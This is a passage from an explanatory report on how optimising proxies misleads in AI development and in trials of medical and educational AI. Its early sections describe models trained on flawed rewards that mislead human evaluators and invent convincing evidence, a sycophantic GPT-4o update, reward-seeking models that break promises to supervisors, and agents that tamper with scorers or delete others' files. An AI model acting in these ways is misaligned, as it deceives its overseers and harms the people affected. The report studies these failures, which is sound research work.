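where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation has little to offer and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data helps slowly. To double the gain that the data can support, log *M* must become four times as large, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

### Training on human approval

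In these experiments, the gold model's score counted as the truth by definition. Human graders can be wrong, and training may exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in both tasks did not know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

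| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, model of ratings for such arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

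Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the reading experiment. The software cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. They repeated one of the two reading set-ups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

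The original reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model and its grader the relevant information. They may be more relevant to the hospital's problem, because a cardiologist who rates a treatment plan without knowing whether the patient will survive is like a reward model that was never given the passage. If nobody can tell which plans are best, training on the ratings will mostly teach the AI to write plans that cardiologists find convincing.

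### Feedback after the consequences

People might give more useful ratings if they knew what happened next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants in two ways. One assistant learned from feedback given straight after the conversation. The other learned from feedback given after a language model had simulated the customer's purchase and whether the product met the customer's needs. In both cases, another language model gave the feedback in place of a human.

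The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two assistants to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. At the end of the conversation, people rated the assistants almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the other. After buyers learned whether the product had the feature, the first assistant's rating was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. Their regret rates were 64% and 23%.

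Liang and colleagues also calculated the true value of each purchase. A product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1 depending on its price. The average was −0.16 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the one trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first assistant's advice, but the immediate ratings did not show this.

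The method works because an assistant can persuade a customer to expect 8K resolution, but this doesn't change whether the simulated product has it. The simulation was easy because the researchers knew every product's features. To use this method, the hospital would need a simulator that predicts five-year survival under unfamiliar treatment plans. That simulator would itself be a proxy with errors, and training would favour the plans whose benefits it overestimated.

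### A flattering model that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

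The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattering answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering, and an A/B test using the same ratings will make this look like an improvement. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they gave OpenAI only a general sense of unease to weigh against favourable numbers.

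### When the AI aims at the grader

The GPT-4o update could become flattering without any knowledge of its graders. A more capable model may infer how its grader judges answers and aim directly for a high score, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims.

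Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a model for reward-seeking by changing what it believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise.

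The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

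The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the extra training look like an improvement. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style. On average across 14 evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users and leadership. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the results. These were unfinished versions of one model, so the percentages don't show how released models behave.

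The security company Gray Swan has directly measured how often released models cheat. Its test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), has 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model.

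Such large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its own cybersecurity tests that the details of training, including training meant to align the model with its developers' aims, strongly affect cheating. A low cheating rate in tests is still only a proxy for good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cheating. A reward-seeking model may also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

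### Keeping one proxy out of training

An obvious safeguard is a held-out proxy, which the developer never uses in training. Suppose the hospital has a second proxy for the 100 plans, with an error that is independent of the first proxy's error and the same size. The winning plan scores 3.5 on the first proxy but on average 1.8 on the second, which is its true value. The second proxy corrects the exaggeration because luck on the first proxy doesn't affect the second score.

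This works only to the extent that the errors are independent. If the two proxies share half of their error variance, the second will show 2.7, and the hospital will still overestimate the plan. Wen and colleagues' programming task had a similar problem. The reward in training depended on two simple tests, and the evaluators later wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these new tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first one. People tend to write similar simple tests, so the new ones had many of the same gaps.

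A held-out proxy also loses its independence if developers use it to choose between models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-*n* sampling over-optimised the reward by selection alone, without changing the language model. Suppose a developer makes five versions of an AI, keeps the one with the best held-out score, and makes the next five from it. In each round, the new versions differ in true value and in held-out error, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner gains 1.64 points on the held-out proxy and 0.82 in true value. After five rounds, the AI's held-out score has risen by 8.2 and its true value by 4.1, even though nobody has trained it on that proxy. With heavy-tailed errors, most of the true gain could disappear.

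Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but developers can still choose between models by their published scores. The hospital could slow the process by checking the held-out proxy rarely and reserving another to use only once, for the final decision.

### Other ways to reduce the damage

Averaging several proxies reduces their independent errors. If the hospital averages four proxies, each with an error standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan out of 100 scores 2.8 and is worth 2.2. With only one proxy, the chosen plan is worth 1.8. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all four share, such as missing the same side effect. The weights also matter, because the reward signal OpenAI added appears to have made GPT-4o worse by weakening a better one.

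Limiting optimisation keeps the AI closer to behaviour that people have already observed. Developers often do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they suspect this depends on the settings. Developers still have to decide when to stop, and in practice they don't have the gold score that would show the best moment. Aouad and colleagues' result helps by relating the limit to the amount of data, but it doesn't give an exact stopping point. A strict limit also restricts the benefit, because an AI that must prescribe almost exactly as the cardiologists do can't be much better than they are.

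Developers can also collect new feedback as the AI changes, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of answers the AI now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, this reduces the later decline in the gold score but not the part of the gap that comes from ordinary random error. Collecting more feedback also won't remove blind spots that the old and new feedback share.

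Delayed feedback from real patients addresses those blind spots most directly, because a patient's death counts against the AI however convincing its plan was. But this feedback takes years to arrive, and even survival figures can mislead if the hospital uses them to choose among many policies. Suppose it tests 20 policies on 1,000 patients each, and the true five-year survival rate is 80% under all of them. The policy with the best results will show a survival rate of about 82.4% by chance. The hospital would have to test that policy again on new patients to find out whether it is really better.

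## What have trials of AI found when a later outcome was also measured?

In some trials of AI, researchers have measured both a proxy and a result closer to what patients or students need, so we can check whether a gain on the proxy came with a gain on that result. In nearly all of these trials, the AI assists a person who still makes the decisions, and none tests a superhuman policy acting alone.

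### Breast cancers found at screening and between screenings

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which tested whether AI could reduce the work without causing radiologists to miss more cancers. At four sites in southwest Sweden, a computer randomly assigned each mammogram to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and on riskier mammograms the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists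 decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The proxy is the number of cancers found at screening. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. A later analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), reported a larger difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. It also reports 44% less reading work with AI.

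Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women. Some breast cancers would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime, and finding one of these (overdiagnosis) can lead to unnecessary treatment. The risk is greatest with low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. In the first analysis, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without it, so in situ cancers made up 22 of the 41 extra cancers. The European panel says that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. That is somewhat reassuring, but a cancer's features at diagnosis don't show how it would have developed if nobody had found it.

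Lång and colleagues mention two earlier technologies that scored well on this proxy. After clinics introduced older detection software, they found about a third more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones, and the software caused more false alarms. Tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

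Interval cancers are those that a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Their number is also stronger evidence than the detection rate. Finding more harmless cancers raises the detection rate but does little to reduce the number of interval cancers, because harmless cancers would rarely have come to light between screenings. To reduce that number, radiologists must find cancers that would soon have caused trouble.

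Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report this outcome for all 105,934 women in the trial, apart from 19 whom they excluded:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
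| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Because the AI would save work, the investigators decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one extra for every 2,800 women. The rate with AI was 12% lower than the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the requirement because even an 18% increase is just within the 20% margin, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes an increase.

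The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most of it comes from the higher detection rate, which is the proxy in question. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so finding a harmless cancer raises it. With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%.

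Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. If these estimates are right, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. They may be dangerous cancers found early or cancers that would never have caused harm. The next rounds of screening should help distinguish the two, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in those rounds if AI is helping to find them early.

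Interval cancers are still a proxy for deaths. Many women with an interval cancer survive, and some women die of cancers found at screening. Detecting an effect on deaths would take a far larger trial. If 3 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years without AI, and AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 495,000 women per arm by the sample-size formula given earlier.

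### Three panels on AI in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps that might become cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. The usual proxy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. Patient Care Online's *AGA* (2025) reports that in a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants, this rate was 44.8% with AI and 37.4% without it. Most of the difference came from tiny polyps that were unlikely to become cancer.

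None of these trials measured how many people later developed cancer, so nobody can use them to calculate a surrogate threshold for adenoma detection. The main evidence for the proxy comes from comparisons between doctors, which show that patients whose doctors have low detection rates are more likely to develop colorectal cancer. But a doctor who finds many adenomas may also be better at finding the most dangerous ones and removing them completely, so software that raises another doctor's detection rate to the same level might not prevent as many cancers.

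To estimate the effect on cancer, researchers simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues report in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* that the model used the association between doctors' detection rates and how often their patients developed cancer. The model therefore assumes that a higher detection rate brings the same benefit when software produces it. The table shows the results per 10,000 people.

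| Over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On these estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is much more certain than the benefit, because finding more polyps leads directly to more follow-up, whether or not those polyps would have become cancerous.

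In March 2025, three expert panels published advice based on the 44 trials and the simulation. The *BMJ*'s panel, in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, made a weak recommendation against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation in its guideline, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, by Sultan and colleagues.

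The panels differed mainly over how to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against a fairly certain burden. ESGE's panel chose between two prepared statements, both describing the benefit as uncertain. The statement in favour gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer and death than to the burden of extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, while the statement against did the reverse. The vote was 13 to 6, so four changed votes would have reversed the advice. Bretthauer and colleagues note that the *BMJ* panel found no relevant studies of what patients want from this software, so both panels had to guess what a well-informed patient would choose.

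The panels also had different members and tasks. ESGE selected its panel from its own members with expertise in colonoscopy, while the *BMJ* panel included three patients and seven specialists in research methods. ESGE's advice covers only screening and surveillance, whereas the *BMJ*'s also covers patients with symptoms. The AGA considered costs, which the *BMJ* panel left for a later update. It isn't possible to tell how much each difference mattered.

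Better evidence about cancer could settle part of the disagreement. If the simulation is right about the 11 cancers, a trial would need about 98,000 people per arm, followed for ten years, to detect the difference reliably. Even then, patients and doctors could disagree about whether preventing those cancers is worth the extra colonoscopies.

### Clinical errors and recovery in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green signal means the tool found no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but can then ignore it.

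*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Penda, which runs the clinics, randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic received the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

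The calls reached only about 39% of patients, so they provide little evidence of whether the tool helped. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Some may have been satisfied because they got the drug they wanted, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged its clinicians by how few patients went elsewhere might therefore reward bad prescribing.

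The physicians' ratings have a different weakness, since physicians saw only what the clinician had written. By the end of the study, typical notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32%, but some of that fall may be only because clinicians wrote down more of what they had asked. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If these disagreements were random, they wouldn't favour either group, though any shared preference for fuller notes would favour the AI group.

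A language model that graded the same kind of records found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, a larger reduction than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, because the clinicians using the tool had been writing notes for another language model to check. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, having a missed diagnosis, or dying. Physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in judged whether treatment had failed.

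Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. The adjusted result is encouraging but compatible with no benefit or slight harm.

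The physicians' ratings again clearly improved with AI. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. However, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, whether clinicians prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly, or whether they diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons had few patients, but they give another reason to suspect that the notes improved more than the care.

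The trial was too small to find a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but the adjusted estimate was about half that size, or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require about 10,800 patients per arm, or about 16,200 with the trial's own allowance for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

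The two studies show that physicians' ratings can improve markedly while the effect on patients is too small to detect among 9,347 people. A health service that had only the ratings could easily have expected a much larger effect. The studies don't show that the ratings are useless.

### Better practice and worse exams

In schools, a later outcome can be measured much sooner. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes. The tutor had the correct solutions and gave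 hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did about as well in the exam as those without AI. These results allow for differences between the groups, such as previous grades.

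Practice scores are normally a reasonable proxy for learning because students have to solve the problems themselves. When students used the chatbot, their scores partly measured what GPT-4 could do. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer. The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, so Bastani and colleagues also checked whether its mistakes had misled students. On problems where it often reasoned wrongly, students did much worse in practice but hardly any worse on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that the main problem was that students relied on the chatbot instead of working out the answers themselves. A newer model that made fewer mistakes would probably raise practice scores further without solving that problem.

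Students' own judgement was no better as a proxy. Those who had used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. The exam followed the practice in the same session, so it too is only a proxy for what students remember months later.

Other studies of learning have found different results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Independent graders preferred the essays written with AI. The AI group also scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, and the gain was still there a week later. One reason for the gain was that students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Whether the quality of AI-assisted work is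 a good sign of learning may therefore depend on how students use the time they save.

PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a study of 26,811 Chinese pupils over 30 months. AI use was associated with 18% higher homework scores and 20% lower scores in closed-book exams. The result resembles the one for the ordinary chatbot, and the study covers a much longer period, but it is weaker evidence about cause because pupils chose whether to use AI.

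In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some Turkish teachers an AI assistant, which the teachers used mainly to prepare lessons and exercises. Motivation among these teachers' students fell by 0.11 standard deviations. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that average exam scores did not change, which masked a drop among students whose teachers had been weaker before the experiment.

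### From assistants to an AI that decides alone

It is hard to use trials of AI assistants to predict what would happen if an AI made the decisions. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red warnings and found that clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. Advice that isn't followed reduces the measured effect, just as agreement between the AI and the doctors does. If doctors followed the hospital's AI for a random fifth of patients, a trial would show only a fifth of the benefit of always following it.

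The hospital could not simply multiply the result by five, because doctors don't ignore advice at random. They may reject the most dangerous plans, in which case an AI acting alone would do more harm than the trial suggests. They may also reject the best plans because they don't understand them.

MASAI gives some direct evidence about letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist. In the first analysis, 30,464 of the 39,996 women in the AI group had AI risk scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in only six of them. If the AI had cleared all these women on its own, radiologists would have had about three quarters fewer mammograms to read, but at least six of the 244 cancers found would have been missed. The true number could be higher, because only one radiologist read each of these mammograms and could see that the AI had rated it low-risk.

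Screening is easier to verify than the choice of heart drugs, because a biopsy can show within days whether an area the AI marked is cancer, even if no radiologist would have noticed it.

These proxies would have the same faults if the AI were more capable, and some might get worse. An AI that was better at spotting tiny abnormalities could find many more harmless cancers, and one that wrote excellent notes could impress physicians without improving care. An early count of something patients suffer from, such as new heart attacks, would be harder to improve without helping patients.

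MASAI also shows that a large trial can fit into routine care. The image storage system automatically assigned women to the two groups, and only 0.2% of the women who came for screening in the first analysis opted out. The investigators used the regional cancer registry to help identify cancers. The first woman entered the trial in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. The hospital could build random assignment into its prescribing system and count deaths from official records, though its supplier might replace the AI before the results arrived.

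## Can past records, consistency checks or expert review replace the outcome?

A hospital that can't wait five years for outcomes already has records of which treatments past patients received and whether they survived. In some of those cases, the doctors did what the AI would have done. Off-policy evaluation uses such cases to estimate how well a policy would perform before anyone follows it.

### Reweighting old cases

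Suppose the AI would give a certain drug to everyone, and the hospital has records of 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases. The doctors gave the drug to 200 of the mild cases, of whom 95% survived, and to 800 of the severe cases, of whom 70% survived. Overall, 75% of the patients who took the drug survived. That figure is too low for the AI's policy, because the doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases. Off-policy evaluation corrects this by counting each mild case 5 times (1/0.2) and each severe case 1.25 times (1/0.8), which restores the original mix of patients:

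(5 × 190 + 1.25 × 560) / 2,000 = 82.5%

This is importance sampling. If treatment involves several decisions, the weight of a record is a product over all of them:

weight = ∏ *P*(action | AI's policy) / *P*(action | doctors' policy)

If the AI always picks a single action, the method gives zero weight to any record in which the doctors departed from the AI's choice even once. With 20,000 records, five decisions each, and doctors who agree with the AI half the time at each decision, 20,000 × 0.5⁵ = 625 records are usable, and each counts 32 times. If the doctors agree one time in ten, the expected number is 20,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.2, so probably no record is usable. The method therefore works best for an AI that does roughly what doctors already do.

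Researchers can instead build a model of how patients respond to treatment and use it to simulate the AI's policy. This uses all the records, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and, given enough data, give an accurate estimate if either one is correct.

All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If nobody had recorded severity in the example, the hospital would know only that half of all patients got the drug. It would count each treated patient twice and get 75% again. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) warns that agreement between several methods doesn't prove the estimate is correct, since they share this assumption.

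### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained an AI on past cases to choose the doses. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, this AI, called the AI Clinician, learned from 17,083 intensive care patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and suggests new doses every four hours.

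Komorowski and colleagues reported that the estimated value of the AI's treatment was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment, and that mortality in a separate set of patients was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the AI's.

Five months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) how both kinds of evidence can mislead. The group included three of the AI Clinician's five authors. They trained a similar policy on sepsis patients from the same database and tested it on 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, at about 4 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

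With so few patients, the estimates were unreliable. One method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because it counted only patients whom doctors had given neither, and those patients were less ill. A simulation implied no deaths, although 21% of the patients in the data had died.

Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference between the AI's dose and the doctor's dose. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two matched. This isn't good evidence for the AI, because they got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and these policies mostly recommended small doses, so the patients whose doses matched were mostly healthier.

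Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, partly because a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that only the healthiest patients counted towards that policy's score. They argued that the AI Clinician didn't have this advantage because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This reasonably answers the criticism about the no-drug policy but doesn't address the U-shaped curve.

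They also pointed out that the AI chose only among actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action. That may be enough to exclude bizarre treatments, but 5% agreement is far too low to evaluate a sequence of decisions. If doctors agreed with the AI 5% of the time at each of five decisions, the hospital would need about 3.2 million records to expect one that matched the AI on all five.

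Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 90-day survival rather than a proxy because treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can reduce long-term survival. It was still difficult to estimate survival under a policy that nobody had followed. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for clinical use and said it needed prospective testing.

### Later work on sepsis

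The choice of evaluation method can determine which policy looks best. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the definition of the reward. In some set-ups, a policy that chose treatments at random beat the trained ones. A researcher could make almost any policy look good by trying several methods and reporting the most favourable one.

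Off-policy evaluation is more convincing when there is only one decision to evaluate. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low. They derived a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. When treatment matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

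This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, but it is fragile. When the rule recommended vasopressin and the patient received it, doctors started it in the recommended hour in only 14% of cases. The result was no longer significant when the researchers divided time into two-hour steps, or when they gave each part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the rule and surviving, each by a factor of about 1.46. A doctor's bedside impression of the patient might well be such a variable.

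Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule. The trial listing *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a planned Cleveland Clinic pilot that would randomise about 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. If 40% of patients would otherwise die and early treatment multiplied the odds of death by 0.81, a trial would need about 1,500 patients per arm to detect the effect. That is a large trial, but it wouldn't involve years of waiting for outcomes, because patients with septic shock usually die or recover within weeks.

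Researchers are now applying the same approach to language models, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026). Zhao finds that the field has many policies and few prospective studies, but still considers past records useful for identifying promising treatments and for finding out when a policy is too unlike current practice to evaluate without a trial. The hospital could check for that problem in an afternoon by counting its usable records.

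### Outcomes that no record contains

Collecting more records doesn't help evaluate treatments that doctors never gave. A record shows what happened after the action someone took, not what would have happened after a different one. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. For instance, a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid theirs.

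Suppose the AI and the doctors agree on 80% of patients, of whom 85% survive. These patients contribute 0.80 × 85 = 68 percentage points to survival under the AI. The other 20% could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, because no record shows how they would have fared on the AI's plans. Overall survival under the AI could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 88%, compared with 75% under the doctors. To narrow this range, the hospital has to assume that the patients in the other 20% would have responded like others who received such plans, if there were any.

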